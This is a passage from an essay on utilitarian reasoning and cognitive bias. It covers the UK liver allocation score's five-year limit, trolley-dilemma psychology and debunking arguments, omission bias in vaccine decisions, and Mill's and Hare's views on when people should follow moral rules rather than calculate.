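The limit meant that many younger people needed very severe liver disease before their score was likely to bring an offer, while some older people could reach such a score without being ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The comparable American and European systems favoured neither age group. Narayanan and colleagues describe the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose story the *Financial Times* reported in 2023. She learned of the score by accident, and found that her doctors couldn't override it and that she had no way to appeal.

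In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients gain. The developers had chosen five years because they lacked data for longer periods. But leaving later years out of the sum counts them as zero, and any reasonable guess at a young recipient's future would have been more accurate.

The score's predictions were also faulty. It used different formulas for patients with and without cancer, and predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Cancer patients therefore rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formulas in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

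### The defence and the review

The official defence of the scheme is that it reduced deaths. Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared its first two years with the period before in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. The risk of dying on the list also became more equal across age groups. These are real benefits, and a critic who wants to return to the old system has to justify the additional deaths on the waiting list.

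The fall in deaths doesn't show that the score maximises years of life. Narayanan and colleagues point out that predicted survival after a transplant is nearly the same for everyone, so the score mostly measures how soon a patient will die without one. They suspect that deaths fell because the score does this better than the old formula, or because livers now go to the neediest patients anywhere in the country. Either change would reduce deaths without anyone comparing how much life each patient would gain from a transplant.

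Later figures are also less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, follows patients for a year after they join the list. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant in that time. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The score may not have caused the worse years, because the pandemic interrupted the scheme in 2020 and transplant centres closed the following winter, but the early improvement has not continued in every year.

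In April 2025 seven patient organisations responded jointly to a formal review of the scheme. Their statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asks for more weight on years of life beyond the fifth and for a measure of quality of life. One patient who had waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." A count of days alive values those years the same as healthy ones, and surviving a long wait while ill lowers a patient's score.

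Besides lengthening the period, the draft review recommended a simpler score based on need, which could include quality of life, and an appeals process, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*. It also advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, welcomed these changes but complained that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have. The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who had co-written criticisms of the score, would lead the review's implementation with the statistician Lisa Mumford.

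A five-year limit would have the same effect on the choice between schemes A and B. A delivers all 300 of its units in the first year. B delivers 20 units a year for 20 years, so only 100 of its 400 units fall within the limit, and A appears better by 200 units. B would draw level only if the public body counted 15 years. An official who used the five-year limit could be impartial between all 110 people, make no arithmetical error, and still choose the scheme that does less good.

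### Claims within a frame

Some frames seem legitimate because people have claims within them. A father cutting a cake for his children doesn't give one a smaller slice because she got a better birthday present in March. Workers who have paid into a pension fund have a claim on it that strangers lack, even if the strangers would benefit more from the money. An outsider who insisted on looking at everyone's total welfare would ignore these claims, and the father and the workers could reasonably object.

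A utilitarian can accept many rules like cutting a cake into equal slices, because they prevent quarrels and let people plan, but she would add that they have limits. If one child has had nothing to eat all day, equal slices are no longer obviously fair, and a father dividing the cake has to consider more than the cake to see why.

Claims of this sort do not justify the choices in the experiments. The 600 people in the disease problem have the same claims whether an official talks about saving them or letting them die. The pair of gambles affects one person, who would rather lose $750 than $760. Bob has no special claim to one-cent tokens, since he can only exchange them for money. It would be different if the things being shared mattered separately. For example, a society can reasonably insist that everyone has one vote, without giving poorer people extra votes to make up for their lower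 wages.

The liver score is a harder case because patients do have competing claims. Someone who will probably die within nine months can argue that her need is more urgent than that of someone with more than two years to live, whatever happens a decade later. Many people would agree, and in practice the score has favoured the more urgent patient. But this is a reason to rank patients by urgency, as the review proposed, not to measure the benefit of a transplant and ignore every year after the fifth.

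The patient group that objected in 2015 made a different claim, that younger patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives". This widens the frame to include years already lived. If a 31-year-old and a 65-year-old would each gain ten good years, a utilitarian who counts only years of life is indifferent between them, since the past is the same whoever gets the liver. A prioritarian has to decide whether to judge who is worse off over a whole life or at the time of the decision. The person who dies at 31 has had much less over a whole life, but the 65-year-old may be sicker and closer to death when the decision is made. More survival data would not settle which comparison matters, but either way, a prioritarian still needs to know what each patient would gain after the fifth year.

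## What the biases show about utilitarianism

Utilitarians can use the evidence of bias against their critics. Many objections to adding up welfare rest on reactions to particular cases, such as the conviction that rescuers should free Jones however many people are watching the match. If a change of wording can reverse people's choice between two programmes for the same 600 patients, their reactions to Jones may be unreliable too. Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it explains where a belief came from in a way that removes the reason for holding it. The best-known version came from experiments on how people judge runaway-trolley cases.

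### Switches and footbridges

In the switch case, a trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although either act kills one person and saves five.

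An obvious explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means, whereas the person on the side track dies as a side effect. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tested this with a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if it did not hit the person on the loop. Diverting the trolley now uses that person as a means, but most people still approve. Physical contact also seems to matter. In an experiment that Caviola and Greene describe, 31 per cent approved of pushing the man by hand, and 59 per cent of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. A later study in 45 countries found that using someone as a means and harming them with direct physical force both influence moral judgements.

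The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the pattern with a dual-process account in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). He distinguishes emotions that work like an alarm, issuing a simple command such as "Don't do it!", from emotions that work like a currency, giving each consideration some weight. He argues that alarms produce most deontological judgements, meaning judgements that an act is wrong even though it would have the best results. Utilitarian judgements require weighing costs and benefits, which takes slower and more flexible reasoning. When people imagine pushing the man, the alarm usually overrides that reasoning.

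Greene and colleagues tested this account in 2001 by scanning the brains of two groups of nine people while they answered about 60 questions, some moral and some not. They classed a moral dilemma as personal if the proposed act would seriously injure a particular person or group and did not merely redirect an existing threat. Personal dilemmas increased activity in brain areas associated with emotion, such as the medial prefrontal cortex, while impersonal dilemmas increased activity in areas associated with reasoning and working memory. People who approved of the personal harms took longer to answer, 6.8 seconds on average compared with 5.0 for those who disapproved, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction first.

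When Greene's team reanalysed their data without some of the personal dilemmas, they found no reliable difference in response times. Berker (2009) explains in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that the removed cases included questions such as whether an architect may push an unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. Nearly everyone quickly said no, which had lowered the average time for disapproving answers. The moral dilemmas were also poorly classified. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel showed 41 of them to five philosophers, a majority saw a conflict between a utilitarian and a deontological option in only 15.

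The scans fitted the account better, but not perfectly. In a larger study in 2004, activity in the posterior cingulate, a region involved in emotion, predicted utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas. Greene has never claimed that utilitarian judgement is free of emotion, and his distinction between emotions that act as alarms and emotions that act as currencies would allow for this result. But he had little evidence for that distinction beyond his own sense of how the two feel.

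### Patients with brain damage

Brain scans show which areas are active during a judgement, but not whether the judgement depends on them. To find that out, psychologists study people with brain damage. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave Greene's dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that people need for normal emotional responses. The patients were more likely than other people to approve of personally harming someone to save a greater number of lives. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of such studies, adds that these patients decide faster than other people and show less of the sweating that accompanies emotional arousal.

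Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients approved of utilitarian options less often than other people and showed more arousal in skin measurements. Together, these results are better evidence that emotion affects answers to the footbridge case than the response times are.

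It is less clear that the frontal patients were reasoning like utilitarians. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with the same kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, although accepting would leave both players better off. Someone whose emotions had only weakened should accept. The patients also tend to judge an act by its outcome and disregard whether the harm was intended or accidental. Koenigs's patients also had some damage to areas associated with reasoning, so they may have lost more than emotion.

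Another explanation is that they felt less for the person they would have to kill. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar findings in people with frontal head injuries and one form of dementia, and proposes that reduced empathy makes personally harming someone less unpleasant. A person can lose the aversion to pushing a man off a bridge without gaining concern for the five people below. Berker adds that many people with this kind of brain damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives, which makes them odd models for anyone who argues that people should disregard the same emotions.

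### The debunking argument

Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), used Greene's findings to argue that moral philosophers give their intuitions too much respect. Greene developed a similar argument. Following Berker's reconstruction, it runs roughly like this:

1. The judgement that it is wrong to push the man comes from an emotional reaction to harm that is "up close and personal".
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
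3. So the judgement responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. A judgement that responds to something irrelevant is no evidence about what is right.
5. So an objection to utilitarianism that rests on the judgement loses its force.

Singer supports the first premise with an evolutionary account. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They therefore evolved strong reactions to that kind of violence, but not to killing someone by throwing a railway switch. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing existed a million years ago or became possible only in the last two centuries.

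Greene uses the argument against philosophers as well as ordinary people. He imagines a friend who praises some of her dates for their wit and kindness and complains that others are dull. Over several years, she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. One could conclude, without examining any of the reasons she gives, that height explains her taste. Greene suspects that theories of rights are like her remarks about wit, in that they forbid what already feels forbidden and philosophers supply the reasons afterwards.

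Tracing a judgement to emotion or evolution is not enough to discredit it. Fear of a snarling dog is an evolved emotion, and it is often a good guide to danger. Calling the reaction to the footbridge case a misfiring mental shortcut doesn't discredit it either, since nobody can tell that a shortcut has given the wrong answer without knowing the right one. The psychologists who studied shortcuts in reasoning about probability could check people's answers against mathematics, but the two sides disagree about the right answer in the footbridge case. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

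### The missing moral premise

No brain scan could show that closeness is morally irrelevant. Greene and Singer both accept this, and Berker thinks it makes the neuroscience redundant. A judgement that responds to an irrelevant feature is unreliable whether it comes from emotion, reasoning or a single faculty that does both. The argument against it is just as strong without the neuroscience, and critics would then reply with intuitions of their own, for instance that utilitarian reasoning ignores a relevant feature, the separateness of persons.

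Berker also doubts that anyone has identified the feature people respond to. Frances Kamm described a case in which five people in a trolley's path are sitting on a turntable. Pushing the turntable moves them to safety but crushes a bystander. The push meets Greene's definition of a personal harm, but Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene now admits that his definition was wrong. A better definition might pick out a feature that does seem to matter, in which case the second premise would be false.

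Caviola and Greene reply that the moral premise can be one that almost everyone accepts. If a friend phoned from the footbridge to ask for advice, nobody would want to know whether the friend would have to push the man or could use a trapdoor. This is a good reply, and it gives experiments a purpose that Berker overlooks. People don't know how much physical contact influences them until someone varies it and keeps everything else the same. Combined with a modest moral premise, that discovery gives them a reason to distrust part of their reaction. But it came from asking people about trapdoors and did not require a brain scanner.

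The effect of pushing debunks only some of the opposition to sacrificing the man. Replacing the push with a trapdoor raised approval by 28 percentage points, but 41 per cent of people still did not approve. Some of them may have objected to using the man as a means, and it is not common sense that this is irrelevant. Some may also have doubted that his body would stop the trolley. In a 2009 study by Greene's team, participants who could not assume that it certainly would were more likely to condemn pushing him. A utilitarian with the same doubt might condemn it too.

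Most objections to adding welfare do not involve physical force. Nobody has to touch Jones to leave him under the equipment, and the repugnant conclusion contains no violence. A utilitarian would need a different explanation for each of these reactions. One plausible explanation for reactions to very large numbers is that people's concern grows so little with the number affected that they may fail to grasp how bad a billion headaches would be. This weakens the intuition that no number of headaches could outweigh a death. It does not answer Scanlon's argument that viewers cannot pool their complaints, because Scanlon backed his reaction with a reason that does not depend on the size of the audience.

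Greene revised his argument in 2014. He now held that automatic reactions are good guides to familiar problems, because evolution, culture or personal experience has trained them, but that it would take a "cognitive miracle" for them to be reliable about unfamiliar ones. He concluded that people should rely more on conscious reasoning when a moral problem is new. This version avoids the claim that emotion is always suspect. But Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, questions whether anyone can say which moral problems are unfamiliar. The footbridge case is unusual, but people have long experience of deciding whether to harm one person to benefit others.

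### Debunking the utilitarian

An argument from evolution may also undermine the beliefs that utilitarians rely on. Singer anticipated this objection and held that the judgement that five deaths are worse than one is a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's axioms, and not a product of evolution. Natural selection would favour love of one's children and loyalty to one's group, but it would be unlikely to produce equal concern for everyone. Singer developed this argument with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in 2012. He also took the longer response times as a sign that some people had reasoned their way past their first reaction, but that evidence no longer holds up.

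Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants all of this for the sake of argument and asks what the impartial person is supposed to promote. The principle that everyone's good matters equally leaves open what is good for anyone. Utilitarians add that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since creatures that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that people may favour their own children, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which leaves even a perfectly impartial reasoner with nothing to add up.

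De Lazari-Radek and Singer responded that if every theory of welfare can be debunked, none has an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great and then learn that they were all brainwashed. They have lost their reason to think the leader is great at all, so they should not go back to their disagreement as though nothing had happened.

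A utilitarian can answer that feeling pain makes its badness obvious, regardless of how evolution shaped the feeling. Many people find this convincing, but if utilitarians can keep a belief because it is evident on reflection, parents can defend their belief in special duties to their children in the same way.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argues that egoism can withstand evolutionary debunking at least as well as utilitarianism can. We would expect evolution to favour a mixture of concern for oneself and one's relatives, so neither pure selfishness nor pure impartiality is its natural product. Selfishness may be useful for survival, but so is arithmetic, and the usefulness of arithmetic gives us no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

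Crisp nevertheless finds utilitarianism more secure than he once did. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away value for no reason and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own good, and the first group seems to him less rational. He concludes that there is always some reason to produce more happiness when nothing else is at stake. This is close to the weak reading of benevolence that Hurka found in Sidgwick, on which rights or loyalty can outweigh it. Crisp thinks that philosophers who disagree with equally capable colleagues about which moral theory is right should suspend judgement, and that they would do better to study how moral beliefs arise than to keep arguing.

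### Two kinds of utilitarian thinking

The word "utilitarian" may also be misleading in these experiments. Someone who approves of pushing the man agrees with a utilitarian about one case, perhaps for different reasons. In 2011 Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro gave students a set of dilemmas and several personality tests. Those who approved of more sacrifices scored higher on measures of psychopathy, willingness to manipulate others, and the feeling that life is meaningless. If the utilitarian answers are correct, the students who made the fewest moral errors tended to have traits that most people regard as immoral.

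*Sidetracked by trolleys* argues that trolley dilemmas test only whether someone will break a moral rule, which egoists also do. Ordinary people are more willing to sacrifice someone when they themselves would benefit. Their answers also depend on whether the people involved are compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers, which should not matter from an impartial standpoint.

In their 2015 paper *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good*, Kahane and colleagues compared people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with their willingness to give money to people in poor countries, their rejection of favouritism towards compatriots, and how far they identified with all of humanity. People who approved of more sacrifices were no more impartial on these measures, and sometimes less.

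In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), Kahane and others proposed that utilitarian thinking has two dimensions: impartial beneficence, a concern for everyone's welfare even at great sacrifice to oneself, and instrumental harm, a willingness to hurt some people for the sake of a better total. People who give a kidney to a stranger are a striking example of impartial beneficence, and in one respect they are the opposite of cold. They tend to have a large right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and to be unusually good at recognising fear in other people's faces. Researchers have found smaller amygdalae and a poorer ability to recognise fear in people with psychopathy.

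Utilitarianism requires both beneficence and a willingness to harm, but most arguments for it directly support only beneficence. The willingness to harm follows if nothing except welfare matters. Under Sidgwick's axioms, people should give a stranger's good the same regard as their own, and someone who merely feels little when others suffer is no closer to doing that.

A 2018 study by Paul Conway and colleagues partly supports the older interpretation. They used process dissociation, which compares dilemmas where harming someone produces the best outcome with dilemmas where it does not. This separates strong concern for the outcome from weak aversion to harm, either of which can lead someone to approve of a sacrifice. People with antisocial traits showed the weak aversion but no extra concern for the outcome. Others approved of sacrifices because they cared about saving more lives. Researchers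 therefore cannot tell from a single trolley dilemma whether someone who approves of the sacrifice is callous or concerned about the outcome.

Careful reasoning has some connection with utilitarian answers. Caviola and Greene report that people who do better on puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong tend to give more utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas. In one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Asking people to reason from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance also makes them more likely to favour saving the greater number.

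Other results suggest that people don't have to reason their way to the utilitarian answer. When Greene's team gave participants a distracting task in 2008, utilitarian answers took longer but did not become less common. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for a first answer under time pressure, while they were remembering something else, and then let them reconsider. Most of those who ended with a utilitarian answer had given it the first time. The thought that five lives are more than one seems to occur to people immediately and to conflict with their aversion to killing.

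Cold reasoning need not be utilitarian. Without concern for other people, it is as likely to support egoism as utilitarianism. Deontologists can also reason coldly, as Kant did when he concluded that it would be wrong to lie to a murderer about where a friend was hiding, a conclusion that feels wrong to most people.

### Vaccines and omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to an equal or smaller harm from action. In a 1991 study by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, people judged a tennis player who recommended poisonous food to an opponent more harshly than one who knowingly let the opponent eat it, even though both players wanted the same result. To call this a bias is to treat the distinction between acting and not acting as a mistake, and utilitarians and deontologists disagree about whether it is one.

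In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but would kill some children through side effects. Participants said how many deaths from the vaccine they would accept before refusing it. For someone who counts lives, any number below 10 is an improvement. Many participants set a lower limit, and their limits averaged about 5. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000, and so would accept a risk to the child of 10 in 10,000 to avoid a risk of 7.

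Utilitarians call this an error because three more children in every 10,000 would die. It is also hard to defend on other grounds. The child who bears the vaccine's risk is the one it protects, so the usual objection to sacrificing one person for others, that the victim gets nothing in return, does not apply. No principle that could be justified to each child separately would favour the larger risk. Caviola and Greene report that some parents expect to feel worse if the vaccine harms their child than if the disease does. That is understandable, but it concerns the parent's feelings, and refusing the vaccine makes the child more likely to die.

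The parent might have other reasons, such as distrusting the figures or thinking that her own child is less likely than most to catch the disease. These would be sensible in real life, but the experiment specified the risks. Someone could also hold that a person must never cause a death, even to reduce the risk to the same child. Few people accept that rule in general, because it would forbid a dangerous operation that offers a child the best chance of survival.

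The distinction between acting and failing to act is easier to defend when the people harmed are not the people helped. If Jim shoots a villager who has not consented, he does something to that man that he would not be doing to the others by refusing to shoot. Evidence that parents misjudge vaccines does not show that Jim's reluctance is the same kind of error. At most, it suggests that people apply a rule against causing harm where the reasons for it are missing, as often happens with rules that are useful elsewhere.

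*Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) describes an experiment in which opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill two downstream. People who said that no benefit could justify killing fish were less likely to open the dam, and some would not cause the loss of even one species to save all 20.

Bartels found that such refusals depend on how the choice is presented. In his experiments, participants judged policies that either did some harm to prevent a greater one or allowed the greater harm to happen. Moral rules influenced those who saw only one policy. Among those who saw both side by side, approval depended on the total harm, not on whether the policy caused or allowed it.

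A utilitarian will say that the comparison corrected a mistake, as it would have for the people who rated the airport safety measures. Those raters all wanted to save lives, so they had failed by their own standard. But a person who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it has a different standard, and a table of totals may simply distract her from it. Still, if the rule against causing harm were as absolute as some participants claimed, seeing the alternative should not have changed their minds. The result is better evidence against treating the distinction as absolute than against giving it any weight.

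## Whether biased people should calculate

The evidence of bias also counts against trying to live by utilitarian calculation. People who care more about a child whose face they have seen, who stop counting benefits after five years, or who stand to gain from a particular answer will often get the sum wrong. Someone who hurriedly calculates before every act could easily produce less welfare than someone who just keeps her promises and tells the truth.

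Most utilitarians accept this and deny that it refutes their theory. They distinguish a criterion, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how people should decide what to do. On this view, the right act is the one with the best total welfare, but people who calculate welfare badly should decide in some other way, because they will produce more welfare by doing so.

### Mill's almanac

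Mill's critics complained that nobody has time to calculate how each act will affect the general happiness. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, Mill replied that they might as well say nobody can live by Christianity, because there is no time to read the whole Bible before each decision. People have had all of history to learn which kinds of act make people happy or miserable, so someone tempted to steal needn't work out the effects of theft from scratch. Mill compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, which contains tables of the positions of the sun, moon and stars. Navigation is founded on astronomy, but sailors use these tables instead of doing the calculations themselves at sea.

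Mill thought people could still improve many moral rules. He objected only to ignoring the rules and testing each act directly against the greatest happiness, a test he considered necessary only when rules conflict. A lie may be convenient, for example, but it weakens people's trust in one another's word, and much happiness depends on that trust. Mill still allowed lies that keep information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, but he wanted people to define the limits of such exceptions so that they would not spread.

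Mill's almanac analogy answers the objection that people lack time to calculate, but a sailor has no motive to misread an almanac, whereas someone deciding whether to repay a debt may have a motive to misjudge the effects. Critics had also raised this problem, saying that a utilitarian under temptation would see more utility in breaking a rule than in keeping it. Mill replied that every moral system that allows exceptions gives people excuses, and that utilitarians at least have a common standard for settling conflicts. This is fair, but some systems allow more excuses than others, and if any surplus of welfare can justify breaking a promise, a person who wants to break one only has to find a surplus.

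### The archangel and the prole

Temptation has a larger place in R. M. Hare's theory. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) imagined two extreme characters to explain how people should think about moral questions. One, the archangel, has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. He needs no rules or good habits. In any new situation he sees the consequences of every option at once, and he chooses the one he could accept whichever affected person he happened to be. Hare argued that a utilitarian would choose the same act.

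The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, has human weaknesses to an extreme degree. He can't think critically even when he has plenty of time, so he depends on simple rules learned from other people. Hare thought that everyone resembles both characters to some extent, and that the mixture varies from one occasion to another.

Hare called the archangel's kind of thinking critical and the prole's intuitive. Intuitive rules must be simple enough to learn and broad enough to cover situations that are never quite alike. Without them, a person would be like a driver who has forgotten how to drive and has to decide at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. The rules also need feelings behind them. Hare imagined smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying about it to the border guards. He would be sure he ought to lie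 but would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. Hare refused to call moral rules "rules of thumb" because a navigator who departs from a rule of thumb feels no such guilt.

In his chapter in Sen and Williams's edited book, Hare gave critical thinking three uses. People need it when rules conflict, as when a father has promised his children a picnic and an old friend from Australia turns up for a single afternoon. More rarely, they need it when a case is so unusual that the ordinary rules may not fit. But its most important use is to choose the rules. People should do this in "a cool hour", when they can investigate the facts and are not tempted to favour themselves. Under stress they should normally follow the rules they have.

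To choose a rule, one has to consider what would happen if people accepted it, and weight each result by how likely it is. Hare's example was seat belts. In a few collisions a belt makes things worse, perhaps because the driver would otherwise have been thrown clear of a burning car. But if belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one. Hare thought novelists such as D. H. Lawrence had misled the public about marriage by presenting cases in which fidelity makes people unhappy as if they were common.

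A rule's effects also depend on how people misuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes the good that comes from following a rule from the good that comes from accepting it and intending to follow it. A rule permitting adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a complete ban if everyone applied it correctly. But a seducer could persuade himself that almost any marriage was breaking up, so the ban may be the better rule to teach.

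Hare used the two levels to answer familiar objections to utilitarianism. In one, a sheriff hangs an innocent man because it will do more good than harm and nobody will find out. Hare replied that well-brought-up people are bound to recoil from this, and that utilitarians should be glad, because killing innocent people does harm in almost every case anyone will meet. He said the same about Jim and the villagers. His reply explains why people would recoil even if utilitarianism were true, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken, since someone who believes innocent people have a right not to be killed would expect the same reaction.

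### A promise and a small bias

Hare warned that people easily "cook" their calculations to suit themselves. Suppose Clara has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday, and then someone offers her a concert ticket. She estimates that if she goes to the concert, she will gain 22 units of welfare and the neighbour will lose 20, so breaking the promise seems to do slightly more good than harm. But Clara wants to go, so she may have overestimated her own gain and underestimated the neighbour's loss. If each estimate is off by 10 per cent, her true gain is 20 and the neighbour's true loss is about 22, and breaking the promise would do slightly more harm than good. Errors of 5 per cent in each figure would be enough to reverse the result.

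Clara might also leave a harm out of her calculation. If she pretends to be ill, the neighbour will never know that she broke her word, and she may conclude that her dishonesty does him no harm. Hare disagreed, because he counted the satisfaction of people's desires even when they never learn the outcome. He thought that someone who promises a dying friend to look after his children, and then does nothing, harms that friend. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain cannot count this as a harm to the friend, because a dead man feels neither.

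Self-interest can distort estimates even when people are trying to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues assigned people to opposite sides of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same evidence and predicted how much, up to $100,000, a judge would award. The researchers paid them extra for accurate predictions. When people knew their side before reading, those representing the injured man predicted about $18,600 more than their opponents. When they learned their side only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. When the pairs negotiated, 28 per cent of those who had known their sides from the start failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Much of the bias therefore seems to have entered while people were reading the evidence, too early for a resolution to be fair at the end to prevent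 it.

A mistake in one close decision matters little, but mistakes add up. Suppose Clara faces a hundred temptations to break a promise. Keeping the promise is better by 4 units in 95 of them, and breaking it is better by 20 in the other five. The table compares four ways she could decide, using invented figures for her mistakes.

| How Clara decides | Promises rightly broken | Promises wrongly broken | Welfare compared with never breaking one |
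|---|---|---|---|
| As an archangel would | 5 | 0 | +100 |
| By her own estimates | 5 | 40 | −60 |
| By a rule without exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By a rule with an exception for emergencies | 4 | 2 | +72 |

Clara does worse by calculating than by following the strict rule if her estimates lead her to break more than 25 promises wrongly. If she were less biased, calculating would be the better method. The best method therefore depends on the person, so a utilitarian cannot recommend calculation to everyone.

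In *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules* (2010), the psychologists Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued that calculation is clearly the best method only in the narrow range of cases where people can anticipate the consequences unambiguously. In other cases, following a moral rule may lead to better results. Trolley dilemmas favour calculation because the experimenter specifies every option and outcome. Real bystanders would be far less certain, and might overlook a harmless way to warn the people on the track.

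Their argument doesn't favour rules everywhere. In the vaccine case, comparing two death rates serves children better than a rule against causing harm. Health authorities can also check such figures against what happens to thousands of patients. Clara, by contrast, is deciding about a single Saturday, and if she goes to the concert she will never find out exactly how much harm her absence did.

### Knowing when to leave the rules

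Clara's most successful method in the table requires her to recognise an emergency. If she has to drive an injured child to hospital, the child might gain 500 units while the neighbour loses 20, and no modest bias could reverse that result. Close cases are harder. If each of her figures might be wrong by 10 per cent, she should break a promise only when the estimated gain is at least 22 per cent larger than the estimated loss. But she doesn't know how biased she is, and she may be more biased when she is more tempted.

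Hare thought philosophers could not say when people should think like archangels, because that depends on each person's powers of thought and character. He warned that people who overrate themselves risk becoming "fallen archangels". In his chapter in Sen and Williams's collection, he repeated Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more prone to. Some people apply rules too rigidly, but Hare suspected that he was too ready to drop them. The advice is sensible, but a person who misjudges her neighbour's loss may also misjudge her own character.

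Some safeguards do not require much self-knowledge. People can decide on exceptions in advance, as Mill wanted for lies, and they can be more suspicious of exceptions that benefit them. The smuggler at the Berlin Wall is running a serious risk for someone else, so self-interest is unlikely to explain why he thinks he should lie. When Babcock and colleagues asked people in a later experiment to list the weaknesses in their own side of the lawsuit, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. Some biased people can therefore learn to estimate better and need not stop estimating.

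Hare accepted that anyone who keeps to good rules will sometimes do less good than she could have. Following the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, he called an act rational if, when the person decided, it was the one most likely to be right, and he thought nobody should blame her if it turned out to be wrong. A teacher could try to prevent such mistakes by adding more exceptions to the rules, but people might then misapply the exceptions and make more mistakes overall.

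Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, asks why an act should count as wrong if nobody should be blamed for it. In their 2014 book on Sidgwick, de Lazari-Radek and Singer had accepted that people should use rules to make decisions and that public morality should be based on rules. Hooker argues that, if so, there are strong reasons to let the same rules determine which acts are wrong. This view is rule utilitarianism, and it would make a separate criterion for judging acts unnecessary.

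An act utilitarian can reply that people need a separate criterion to discover when a rule is failing. Doctors who follow the best available guidelines deserve no blame if a patient dies, but they still need to know that another treatment would have saved her. Hooker could agree that the other treatment would have been better and still deny that the doctors acted wrongly. The dispute makes little difference to what Clara should do on Saturday, since both sides would tell her to follow the best rules. It matters more when breaking a rule would certainly do more good, because only the act utilitarian must then say that keeping the rule is wrong.

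### Living at both levels

Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie doubted that one person could think at both of Hare's levels. If Clara knows that the rule about promises is only a means to greater welfare, she may struggle to treat it as binding when breaking it seems to produce more welfare. She could follow the rule more easily if she forgot the theory behind it, but Hare expected people to understand both levels.

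Hare answered that a commander in battle can think about tactical details while remembering the aim of victory and the principles he learned in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this analogy fits rules of thumb better than moral rules. A commander who drops a principle because it no longer helps him win has no reason to feel guilty, but Hare wanted people to feel guilty even about a justified lie. Williams argued against Hare, much as he did against Sidgwick, that someone who sees a friend's trust as a reason to be honest cannot at the same time see it only as a means.

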